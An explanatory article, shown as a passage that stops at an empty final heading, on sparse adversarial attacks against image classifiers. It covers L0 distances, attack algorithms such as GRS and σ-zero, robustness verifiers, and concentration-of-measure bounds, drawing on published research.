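# What sparse adversarial attacks reveal about image classifiers that dense attacks do not

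## What is a sparse attack, and what does it measure that a dense attack does not?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that labels a picture as, for example, "frog" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing such examples in image classification. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) point out that spam-filter researchers had encountered the same problem earlier.

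Most later work on images studied dense attacks, which may change every value in the picture, but each only slightly. A sparse attack may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) compares the effect of a dense attack to a slight blur and that of a sparse attack to grains of salt and pepper. Croce and Hein also interpret sparse attacks as a practical test of how well a classifier handles failed camera pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windscreen.

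### Images, scores and margins

To a computer, a greyscale picture is a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 converts them to the 0-to-1 scale, so a change of 8/255 is a shift of eight brightness steps. Most of the evidence in this field comes from three collections of test images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28×28 pixels, CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes at 32×32 pixels, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, usually at 224×224 pixels.

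The classifier turns the list of numbers into one score for each class (researchers call these scores logits) and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), taken over all classes j other than the true class y.

The predicted label is correct as long as the margin is positive. When the margin drops below zero, another class scores higher than the true one and the prediction changes. A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because it has to produce a particular wrong label rather than any wrong label.

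### Measuring the size of a change

Whether an image is "slightly altered" depends on how the change is measured, and sparse attacks differ from dense ones in the measure they use. Four distances are in common use, and each compares the original list with the altered list position by position.

- The L0 distance is the number of positions at which the two lists differ, whatever the size of the differences. It is also known as the Hamming distance.
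- The L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L∞ distance is the largest change at any single position.

A dense attack on a 32×32 colour image might change every colour value by 8/255, while a sparse attack might change only ten pixels, shifting all three colour values of each by 0.5.

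| Distance | Every value moved by 8/255 | Ten pixels moved by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (colour values) | 3,072 | 30 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 2.74 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 0.5 |

The L0 and L∞ distances rank the two changes in opposite order. An L∞ limit of 8/255 rules out the second change, and a limit of ten pixels rules out the first. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so a classifier that withstands every change in one set may still fail on a change in the other. None of the four distances accurately measures what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

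Published figures for colour images are easy to misread because some papers count changed pixels and others count changed features (single colour values). A 32×32 colour image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 features. Croce and Hein count pixels, so a pixel counts as one change if any of its three values differs. Carlini and Wagner regard the alternative, in which an attacker changes one colour but not the others, as not meaningful. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) counts features, so its attack has 3,072 places to choose from on CIFAR-10. A budget of 20 pixels permits up to 60 feature changes, so figures from the two conventions can differ by a factor of up to three even for the same classifier.

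### Budgets, robust accuracy and adversarial training

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make. For sparse attacks, it has one parameter, the budget k. The attacker may change at most k pixels or features, and may give them any values between 0 and 1.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares two families of attack. A fixed-budget attack looks for any change within a given budget k that flips the prediction. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that flips it, so it returns a distance for each image instead of a yes or no. The usual summary for fixed-budget attacks is robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly both before and under the attack. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at a budget of zero and falls as the budget grows. A minimum-norm attack yields this whole curve in one run, because sorting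 the images by distance shows how many flip at each budget. Its usual summary is the median distance, the budget at which half the images flip.

The main defence is adversarial training. An attack alters each training image to raise the classifier's error as far as the threat model allows, and the training procedure then adjusts the classifier to lower its error on the altered images. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) writes this as a min-max problem, with the attack as the inner maximisation and the training as the outer minimisation. The threat model is usually a small L∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel, so the resulting L∞-trained classifier never trains on an image in which the attack has turned a black pixel white.

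### A linear classifier worked through

The difference between the two kinds of attack is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes, where everything can be calculated. The margin is a weighted sum of the 3,072 features plus a constant, and a feature's weight is how much the margin changes when that feature goes from 0 to 1. Suppose that all the weights have the same size, a, and that an image has a margin of 96.376a.

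The worst dense change with an L∞ limit of 8/255 moves every feature by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the margin. Each move lowers it by only about 0.031a, but all 3,072 together lower it by 96.4a, which is enough to eliminate it. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed this accumulation as the cause of adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The L∞ size of the change stays the same however many features there are, but its effect on the score can grow in proportion to their number, so a linear model with enough features can fail under changes too small to see.

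For the sparse attack, suppose the image is mid-grey, so that each feature can move by 0.5 in either direction. Changing one feature by that amount reduces the margin by 0.5a. Changing 192 features reduces it by 96a, which is just short of flipping the prediction, so the attack needs 193 features, or about 6% of them. If the attacker changes all three colours of each chosen pixel, the attack needs 65 pixels.

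Keep the total weight at 3,072a and the margin at 96.4a, but let ten features carry half of that total. Each of the ten now has a weight of 153.6a, and the other 3,062 share the rest at about half of a each. For the dense attack nothing has changed. Its effect is 8/255 times the total weight, the total is what it was, and the prediction still flips at 8/255. The sparse attacker, however, changes one heavy feature and removes 76.8a, changes a second and has removed 153.6a. Two features suffice where 193 did before. (The L2 distance to the flip shrinks as well, from 1.74 to 0.20, so it registers the difference but less starkly.)

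If every feature of a linear classifier can change by up to r, and the dense limit is ε, a sparse attack succeeds once its chosen features hold more than a share ε/r of the total weight, which is 6.3% in the example. When the weights are equal, the attack has to change more than 6.3% of the features, and no other distribution of weights requires more. So with the example's values of ε and r, a sparse attack needs at most 193 features, and it needs only one if a single feature holds more than 6.3% of the weight. A researcher who measures only the dense limit can't tell where between 1 and 193 the classifier lies.

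In a linear model, the L∞ limit depends on the total influence of the inputs relative to the margin, while the L0 count depends on how concentrated that influence is. Demontis and colleagues measure how evenly the weights are spread by dividing the sum of their sizes by the product of the number of features and the largest weight's size. The result is 1 when all weights have the same size and falls towards 1/3,072 as the weight concentrates on one of 3,072 features. For the two classifiers above, it is 1 and about 0.007.

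They also explain which linear classifier is the best defence. Their sparse attacker is limited by the total amount of change (the L1 norm), and the matching training penalty applies to the largest single weight, which pushes all the weights towards a common size. In their tests on spam and malicious PDF files, classifiers trained with this penalty degraded most slowly as the attacker changed more features. On the PDF files, however, the evenness measure misjudged which of two other classifiers was more secure, because the attacker could only raise feature values and the measure ignores direction. The defence has to even out each feature's weight multiplied by how far the attacker can move that feature.

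### Why attacks only approximate the smallest change

The minimum-L0 problem is to find, for a given image x, the change δ with the fewest non-zero entries such that the classifier mislabels x + δ and every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1. For a linear classifier, one only has to rank the features by the most that each can reduce the margin, then change them in that order until the margin is negative. The features' contributions add up without interacting, so no other set of the same size can reduce the margin more.

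In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel can depend on what the attacker has done to another, so the best pair need not include the best single pixel. Trying every set is infeasible because a 28×28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026, *FocusBranch*), and the attacker must also choose new values for the pixels in each set.

A problem can have many candidate sets and still be easy. The linear classifier has just as many, and sorting finds the best one without checking them all. The hardness proof is in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), and it uses the vertex cover problem, a classic problem about graphs. Given points joined by lines, the task is to decide whether one can choose k points so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. This problem is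 NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time, and that such a method would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

Barceló and colleagues build a network that has one input for each point, set to 1 if the point is chosen and 0 if not. The network outputs 1 if the chosen points cover every line and 0 otherwise. It requires only ordinary ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. When every input is 0, no line is covered, so the output is 0. An attacker can flip that output by changing at most k inputs exactly when k points can cover every line. A fast, exact method for the minimum-L0 problem on networks would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

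The proof covers inputs that are either 0 or 1. The same construction works for inputs that take any value in between, because a line with both ends at 0 keeps the output down however far the other inputs rise. The result concerns the worst case, and it leaves open whether trained image classifiers are anywhere near that case. Approximating the answer may also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, for the L1 distance, no efficient method can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons, unless all NP problems can be solved efficiently.

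Practical attacks replace the count of changed features with something smoother. *σ-zero* replaces each feature's contribution to the count, which is 0 or 1, with δ²/(δ² + 0.001), so a change of 0.5 counts as nearly 1 and a change of 0.01 as about 0.09. The attack can then use gradient descent to reduce the total. *SparseFool* (Apostolos Modas, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard, 2018) minimises the L1 distance instead and treats the classifier as linear at each step. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest possible change.

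If an attack succeeds by changing 12 pixels, the true minimum is 12 or fewer, but a failed attack does not prove that more pixels are needed. Proving that no change of k pixels works requires a verifier, a program that covers all the possibilities by calculation. Verifiers are still limited in the size of network and the number of pixels they can handle. Deng and colleagues tested eleven networks, each with at most a few thousand neurons, on 100 greyscale images. After they excluded cases that a known attack had already broken, 740 pairs of a network and an image remained. They proved robustness to any five-pixel change for 641 of those pairs, spending up to half an hour on each. For their largest network, with about 35,000 neurons, and their one CIFAR-10 network, they attempted proofs only for three-pixel changes.

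For larger classifiers, the evidence comes only from attacks, which can overestimate robust accuracy but cannot underestimate it. The overestimate can be large. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports results for two attacks on the same L∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, each with a budget of 20 pixels. Robust accuracy is 23.7% under an attack that Croce and Hein published in 2019 and 4.6% under the paper's own attack.

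### Where the linear picture stops

In a neural network, the gradient at a given image plays a role similar to the weights in the linear example. It gives, for each feature, the rate at which the margin changes when that feature moves a very small distance. Multiplying each rate by how far the feature can move would rank the features, and the sorting method would apply again. How reliable this ranking is depends on how close to linear the network's response is over those larger moves.

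Under small perturbations, a network's scores change roughly linearly. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found excellent agreement between the scores that a linear model predicts and those that networks actually produce, as long as the perturbation is small. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where the creases lie along a line. It found that even a small dense attack crosses many of them, more than a step in a random direction does. Strictly speaking, this refutes the assumption behind Goodfellow's explanation that the original image and its adversarial version lie on one linear piece, as the paper argues. But both findings can be right, because neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope, which keeps a linear prediction accurate across many creases.

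A dense attacker can predict the effect of a step from the gradient more reliably by making the step shorter. A sparse attacker usually can't, because the budget is counted in pixels and using a pixel well usually means changing its colour a lot. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white is a step of L2 length 1.73, about the same as changing all 3,072 features by 8/255, but the whole change is in three numbers. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows that the gradient's error in predicting the effect of such a step is at most λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as that pixel's colour varies. When λ is large compared with the predicted effect, the bound doesn't even guarantee that the margin will go down. The predictions are also poor in practice, with correlations of only 0.10 to 0.28 between the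 predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel across nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers.

A small L0 count is therefore harder to interpret on a deep network than on a linear one. The count alone does not show whether a few positions hold a large share of the influence, as the ten heavy features did, or whether the network responds to an extreme value at some pixel in a way that its gradient at the original image does not predict.

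## How many pixels must change to flip an image classifier?

Changing three pixels flips a normally trained classifier's prediction on most CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 1,024 pixels each, and changing ten flips it on nearly all of them. On ImageNet photographs, which usually have 50,176 pixels, changing 20 flips most predictions and changing 100 flips nearly all. These numbers are upper limits, because a better attack might need fewer. Such counts first drew wide attention in 2017, when Jiawei Su, Danilo Vasconcellos Vargas and Kouichi Sakurai showed that changing a single pixel is enough for some images.

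### Gradient-guided Random Search

Most of the current figures come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which introduced the attack Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Given a budget of k pixels, GRS picks k pixels at random and gives them random colours. At each step it proposes a swap, restoring some of the changed pixels to their original colours and changing the same number of other pixels instead. It keeps the swap only if the classifier's margin is smaller on the new image. Swaps involve up to 80% of the k pixels early in the search and only one or two late in it. The search stops when the prediction flips or after 10,000 steps.

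Keeping only the improvements matters more than any other part of the design. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, and that the attack needs ten of them among its 20. By the paper's calculation, a blind search that moved to every new set of pixels, even a worse one, would succeed at most once in about 70 million steps. An equally blind search that kept only improvements would need about 300 steps, because it would never lose the progress it had made. GRS also did worse in experiments when it accepted every proposal. The robust accuracy it left rose from 6.0% to 17.5% on CIFAR-10 at five pixels, and from 3.3% to 27.3% on ImageNet at 50.

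The gradient only influences which swaps GRS tries. On the normally trained ImageNet classifier, it predicted poorly which new pixels would help, with a rank correlation of −0.17 between predicted and true gains. It predicted better what the attack would lose by restoring a pixel it had already changed (0.43). GRS therefore relies on the gradient less when choosing pixels to add than when choosing pixels to restore. It makes both choices at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the pixels' scores. A pixel that scores one standard deviation above average is 1.3 times as likely to be added as an average pixel. For restoring, the ratio is 2.7.

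GRS sets the red, green and blue values of each new pixel to either 0 or 1, using the sign of the gradient to choose among the eight combinations. This choice was the best of the eight in 23% of cases on the normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier and 21% on the ImageNet one, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. GRS also keeps a list of the pixels it has just proposed without success, and normally doesn't propose them again until it accepts another swap.

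### Counts for normally trained classifiers

The paper tested GRS on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, common networks with 18 and 50 layers, neither of which had adversarial training. The main tests used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images, none of which were used to tune the attack. For comparison, the paper ran sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a random search that doesn't use gradients. Sparse-AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds.

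| Classifier | Pixels changed | Share of the image | Robust accuracy under GRS | Under GRS and sparse-AutoAttack together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 3 | 0.29% | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 5 | 0.49% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 8 | 0.78% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.98% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 20 | 0.04% | 17.2% | 15.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.10% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
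| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.20% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

(The rows for three and eight pixels come from a simpler variant of GRS and 1,000 images.)

The last column is the better estimate of robust accuracy, since one successful attack is enough to show that an image is not robust. At 20 pixels on ImageNet, GRS broke 26 images that sparse-AutoAttack missed, and sparse-AutoAttack broke 22 that GRS missed. Results also depend on the random start. On CIFAR-10 at five pixels, one run of the simpler variant left 5.8% of images unbroken, while two runs from different random starts together left 4.6%. Because a second run can still break new images, the true robust accuracy is probably somewhat lower than even the figures in the last column.

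Cinà and colleagues ran their minimum-norm attack, σ-zero, on the whole MNIST test set against two adversarially trained networks. The attack changed a median of 16 of the 784 pixels for the first network and 9 for the second. With at most 24 pixels changed, it succeeded on 84% of images for the first network and 98% for the second. For a normally trained ImageNet ResNet-18, the median was 5.

One paper reports that flipping an ImageNet classifier takes a median of 5 pixel changes, while in another, a ResNet-50 still gets 17.2% of images right after 20 pixel changes. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the two papers' different counting methods. The networks also differ, and a median doesn't show how many changes the most resistant images need.

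### Why published counts disagree

Cinà and colleagues measured their median of 5 in features, which can lie in as few as two pixels or as many as five. A 50-pixel budget in the GRS tests allows 150 feature changes.

The choice of unit also affects which attack looks strongest. Cinà and colleagues reported that their attack, σ-zero, beat Sparse-RS, both versions of Sparse-PGD and an older attack by Croce and Hein in 17 of 18 configurations, all with budgets in features. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* scored σ-zero in pixels. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at five pixels, σ-zero left a robust accuracy of 26.7%, and Sparse-RS left 6.8%. Part of the reversal is due to running time, because Sparse-RS had 2,000 tries per image in the first comparison and 10,000 in the second. The unit also contributes, because an attack that has changed a pixel's red value can change its green and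 blue values without using more of a pixel budget, but σ-zero penalizes each of those as a further change.

Images that need no attack also lower the median, sometimes by a lot. If the classifier already mislabels an image, Cinà and colleagues record zero changes for it and include the zero in the median. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, trained against attacks with a limited L1 distance, has a median of 20 features. When they disabled parts of σ-zero and ran it on this classifier, the attack changed about 3,064 of the 3,072 features on a typical image, yet it still succeeded within ten features on 23.8% of images. Those must be images that the classifier mislabeled before any attack.

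Half of the correctly classified images have flipped once the overall success rate reaches 61.9%, which is the 23.8% that were misclassified from the start plus half of the remaining 76.2%. The full attack reached about 55% at 24 features and 83% at 50, so the median for images the classifier originally got right is between 25 and 50 features. The published median of 20 therefore understates how many features an attacker must change to flip one of these images.

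The same correction applies to the ImageNet ResNet-18. A weaker attack in the same comparison succeeded on 35.4% of images within 24 features and on 36.3% within 50. Since doubling the budget made almost no difference, the model probably misclassified most of those images before the attack. If it misclassified about a third of all images, then changing five features flips only about a quarter of the correctly classified ones. The median number of features needed to flip a correctly classified image must still be 24 or less, because σ-zero's success rate at 24 features was 82.6%.

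Robust accuracy has a milder version of this problem. It also counts images the classifier misclassified before the attack as failures, so subtracting it from 100% overstates how many images the attack flipped. The difference is small for a CIFAR-10 classifier that makes few mistakes.

The largest distortions in pixel counts come from weak attacks. In greyscale digits, each pixel is a single feature, so differences between counts can't come from the choice of unit. On the first of the two MNIST networks, SparseFool needed to change a median of 469 pixels, more than half the image, while two other attacks needed 49 and 29, and σ-zero needed 16, all on the same images. Running only SparseFool would have made the network look extremely robust to sparse changes.

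The normally trained colour classifiers show a similar spread at a fixed budget:

| Attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 5 pixels | Robust accuracy, ImageNet ResNet-50, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GRS | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 8.7% | 3.7% |
| Croce and Hein's 2019 attack | 23.5% | 48.2% |
| σ-zero, scored in pixels | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| GreedyPixel | 61.1% | 42.2% |

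GreedyPixel, published in 2025, ranks the pixels once by the gradient at the original image, then changes them one at a time in that order without revisiting any. A single ranking like this is enough to attack a linear classifier. For the ResNet-18, at most 5% of images withstand every five-pixel change, but the estimate from GreedyPixel is about 61%. The order of the attacks also differs between the two columns. Croce and Hein's attack is slightly ahead of σ-zero on CIFAR-10 and far behind it on ImageNet, so an attack that does well on one dataset may be weak on another.

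### Larger images need more pixels but a smaller share

Ten of 1,024 pixels is about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and 50 of 50,176 is about 0.1% of an ImageNet image. The number of pixels rises with image size, while the percentage falls. However, the two budgets aren't equally effective, since they leave robust accuracies of 0.1% and 3.3%.

It is fairer to compare budgets that have similar effects. Changing three pixels on CIFAR-10 or 20 on ImageNet fails to fool the classifier on about a fifth of images. With eight and 100 pixels respectively, the attack fails on a little under 1%. Fooling the ImageNet classifier therefore takes roughly 7 to 12 times as many pixels, in an image with 49 times as many. Eight pixels on CIFAR-10 would correspond to 392 on ImageNet if the attacker had to change a fixed share of the image, and to eight if a fixed number were enough. The actual figure, about 100, is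 well away from both.

ImageNet classifiers usually make more mistakes before any attack, which makes the attacks look more effective in this comparison. We can exclude those initial mistakes by measuring how quickly the number of correctly classified images falls as the pixel budget grows. On CIFAR-10, each additional pixel between three and eight roughly halves that number. On ImageNet, halving it takes about 13 more pixels between budgets of 20 and 50, and about 27 more between 50 and 100. The gap between the datasets is wider on this measure, but still smaller than 49-fold.

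These results don't isolate the effect of resolution, because the two classifiers also differ in depth, training data and number of labels (10 versus 1,000). Some of these differences may have opposite effects. Each pixel is a smaller part of the input in a larger image, which should make an attack harder. A longer list of labels includes more similar ones, such as related breeds of dog, which may make an untargeted attack easier because it needs to reach only one of them.

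Smaller images do not always take fewer pixels to flip. MNIST images are smaller than CIFAR-10's, but the two MNIST networks that Cinà and colleagues attacked took medians of 9 and 16 pixels, while three pixels flip most predictions of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The MNIST networks were adversarially trained, and a greyscale pixel gives the attacker one value to change instead of three. Digits may also be easier to tell apart. Classifiers vary a great deal even when the resolution and labels are the same. When GRS could change 50 pixels, the five ImageNet classifiers it was tested on, four of them adversarially trained, had robust accuracies between 3.3% and 26.4%.

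To isolate the effect of resolution, an experimenter would have to resize one set of photographs to several sizes, keep the labels, train the same type of network on each version and run the same attack with an equally thorough search. The experimenter would also have to account for the size of the network's filters, because a three-pixel filter covers a smaller part of a dog's face in a large photograph than in a small one. Enlarging handwritten digits is a simpler version of this experiment, and it matters for the mathematical arguments in the next section.

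### What verifiers prove from below

Only a verifier can show that no smaller change would have worked. Given a group of pixels that may take any values, it calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer, and ends with a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is above zero, no choice of values for those pixels can flip the prediction. If it is below zero, a flip may or may not be possible, because the bound may be too pessimistic.

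A 28×28 image has 16 billion possible sets of just four pixels, too many to check one at a time. CoVerD, the verifier that Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues introduced in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), checks larger groups instead. For example, if the prediction holds when a group of 34 pixels can vary freely, it also holds for every set of four pixels in that group. CoVerD therefore chooses groups so that every possible set of four falls inside at least one.

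If an image has seven pixels, A to G, and an attacker may change two, there are 21 possible pairs. The groups ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF contain every pair, so seven proofs are enough instead of 21. For one MNIST image and a budget of four pixels, CoVerD started with 292,561 groups of about 34 pixels each. The bound succeeded on about 94% of groups of that size, and CoVerD split the rest into smaller groups and checked those. After 659,326 checks, which took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors, it had covered all 16 billion sets of four pixels. Groups of about 41 pixels would have cut the initial number to 137,561, but the bound would have failed on about a third of them, and CoVerD predicted a longer run.

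In their hardest tests, Shapira and colleagues ran CoVerD for up to five hours per image on three small networks, allowing changes to at most five or six pixels. It settled 73% of the cases, either by proving that no such change could flip the classification or by finding one that did. Some six-pixel proofs took 42 minutes or less.

CoVerD's bound was looser than necessary because it let all 34 pixels of a group change at once, although the attacker could change only four. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) replaced it with a bound that respects the four-pixel limit. For a linear function, the worst four-pixel change is the sum of the four largest contributions, by the same sorting argument that solves the linear classifier. The paper proves that the convex hull of the images the attacker can reach is the overlap of the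 box of all valid images and a stretched version of an L1 ball. The new bound is exact for linear functions on that set. A network is not linear, so some error still enters at each layer, but the bound made CoVerD between 1.2 and 7 times faster on its hardest cases, and about three times faster on average.

Their paper also includes exact results for one-pixel changes, which an earlier verifier had calculated for eight small networks. On these networks, one-pixel flips were possible but uncommon. A CIFAR-10 network classified 70 of 100 test images correctly, and nine of those 70 could be misclassified after a one-pixel change. The same was true of 14 of the 487 images that five MNIST networks classified correctly, and 11 of 169 for two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale clothing pictures.

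FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, adds a way to rule out many sets of pixels at once. With a budget of five, it can check whether any attack that includes two particular pixels could succeed, whatever the other three are. A single proof that none can covers 79 million sets of five. Since every set of five contains a pair, proving this for all of the roughly 307,000 pairs would show that no five-pixel attack on the image can succeed. The bound is looser when three of the pixels are unknown, so FocusBranch uses samples to estimate how many pixels to fix at the start. Of the 740 cases at five pixels, FocusBranch proved 641, CoVerD proved 100, and CoVerD with the improved bound proved 375. On convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, FocusBranch almost always had to fix all the pixels from the start, and its advantage there came mainly from checking many groups in parallel.

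Even with these proofs and the known flips, some cases remain undecided. Eleven of the networks were tested at every budget from three to six. Together they classified 1,058 images correctly, counting an image once for each network that got it right.

| Pixels changed | Known to flip | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
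| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

Changing three pixels can flip exactly 118 of the 1,058 correctly classified images, or 11%. The share is between 20% and 21% at four pixels, between 30% and 39% at five, and between 39% and 65% at six. For each of the 91 images that flip at four pixels but not at three, there is a proof that no three-pixel change can flip it, so its minimum is four.

Nine of these eleven networks classify handwritten digits and two classify clothing. The largest has 4,504 neurons. Five of the digit networks were adversarially trained against sparse changes, which generally makes proofs easier. Deng and colleagues tested two networks only at three pixels, using ten images for each. On the larger one, which classifies MNIST digits, they proved robustness for eight of the nine images it classified correctly. On the small CIFAR-10 network, four of nine images were already known to flip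 at three pixels, four were provably robust, and one remained undecided. Proofs are harder for colour images, because three pixels have nine free values, and for deeper networks, because errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer.

A ResNet-50 is far beyond this range. If a 20-pixel attack flips its prediction on a photograph, the minimum could be anywhere from 1 to 20 pixels.

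## Does mathematics guarantee that a few changes suffice?

Mathematics guarantees that a few changes suffice when an input's values are independent of one another. If images with n features were random noise, no classifier could protect most of them against changes to a small multiple of √n features. But photographs are very far from noise, so the same mathematics guarantees almost nothing for them and can't explain why ten pixels are enough.

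### Why √n changes suffice for random inputs

If we toss 3,072 fair coins, one for each feature of a CIFAR-10 image, the number of heads averages 1,536 with a standard deviation of √3,072/2, or about 28. The spread is this small because independent tosses mostly cancel out. Suppose a classifier labels the sequence "A" if at least half the coins show heads and "B" otherwise. To turn an A into a B, an attacker only has to turn over enough heads to bring the count below half. For half of the A sequences this takes about 19 coins or fewer, and 65 coins, or about 2% of the total, are enough for all but 1% of sequences. This share shrinks as the number of coins grows, because the typical surplus of heads grows only as the square root of that number.

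Counting heads is only one way to divide the sequences in half. Concentration of measure means that no other division does much better. In 1995 the mathematician Michel Talagrand published an inequality that makes this precise for the Hamming distance. Let the n coordinates be independent, with any distributions, and let A be any set of inputs, with probability P(A). The probability that a random input is more than k changes away from A is at most

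exp(−k²/n) / P(A).

For any set A with probability one half, whatever its shape, 99% of all inputs lie within 2.3√n changes of A, and all but one in a million lie within 3.8√n.

### From the inequality to sparse adversarial examples

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applied this inequality to classifiers. An image with n features, each between 0 and 1, is a point in the unit cube, and the classifier gives every point in the cube a label. Each class c has its own probability density, and the density bound U_c is the highest value of that density. U_c is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube and large if the class fills little of it. The theorem assumes that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume to class c, an assumption that can fail for at most one class.

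The proof is short. The points that the classifier does not label c fill at least half the cube. By Talagrand's inequality, the points more than k changes away from them have a total volume of at most 2·exp(−k²/n). Only at those points is an image of class c safe. Since the density never exceeds U_c, a random image of the class lands there with probability at most U_c times that volume. So with probability at least

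1 − 2U_c·exp(−k²/n)

the classifier either mislabels the image already or will do so after a change to at most k features. The classifier's design and training play no part in the argument.

For a probability of 99%, k has to be at least √(n·ln(200·U_c)). With U_c = 1 this gives:

| Image | Features n | Changes k | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 65 | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% |
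| ImageNet | 150,528 | 894 | 0.6% |

A sharper version of the inequality in the paper's appendix lowers the three counts to 59, 117 and 818. No proof could bring the CIFAR-10 count much below 65, because a classifier that counts the features brighter than mid-grey behaves exactly like the classifier that counts heads in coin flips.

Talagrand's inequality also holds when each coordinate is a block of several values, so a whole pixel can count as one coordinate. The guarantee is then 74 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 516 for ImageNet. Attacks on normally trained classifiers change the predicted class of nearly all images with about ten pixels on CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet. These classifiers are therefore several times more fragile than the theorem requires, even with the value of U_c that most favours the attacker.

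The paper's guarantee for dense attacks is much weaker. Suppose a classifier depends only on whether one feature is above 0.5. On evenly spread data, a dense attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255 can flip only the 6% of images in which that feature is already close to the threshold, while a sparse attack can flip every image by changing that feature. A classifier that averages all 3,072 features, like the linear classifier with equal weights, has the opposite weakness. Moving every feature by 0.014 flips more than 99% of images, but a sparse attack needs about 42 changes to flip 99%. Every classifier of noise fails under roughly √n sparse changes, though some can withstand small dense ones.

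### A class that fills less of the cube

A moderate U_c raises k only slightly, because k depends on the logarithm of U_c. If ten classes divided the cube into ten equal parts, U_c would be 10 and k would rise from 128 to 153. But U_c can grow exponentially with the number of features. If the images of a class are spread evenly over a box that spans 72% of each feature's range, the box has a volume of 0.72^3,072. U_c is then about e^1009, and k rises to 1,766 changes, or 57% of the features.

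| Share of each feature's range | U_c | Changes k (n = 3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 128 |
| 99% | e^31 | 334 |
| 90% | e^324 | 1,006 |
| 72% | e^1009 | 1,766 |
| 50% | e^2129 | 2,561 |

If the box spans less than about 37% of each range, k exceeds 3,072 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The sharper inequality lowers k for the 72% box to 1,281. Shafahi and colleagues also prove the weaker statement that at least one image of the class is vulnerable, but even this requires 1,278 changes for the same box.

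Photographs fill far less of the cube than any box in the table, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. If a feature's neighbours usually determine its value to within a tenth of its range, U_c is at least around 10^3,072, and both versions of the inequality require more changes than the image has features. Images might even lie on a thin surface with no volume, which would make U_c infinite. For that case, the paper adds a little random noise to every pixel to give the class some volume, then applies the theorem to the noisy images. This makes U_c finite, but it may still be too large to give a useful bound.

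The paper describes three more ways a classifier might resist these attacks. It may refuse to label most of the cube, although an attacker can then push images into the region where it refuses. Reducing images to fewer dimensions, for example by compressing them, could also make classifiers more robust, provided that it lowers accuracy only slightly and does not raise U_c much. Finally, a few changes that fool the classifier may exist but be too hard to compute.

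### Starting from the errors a classifier already makes

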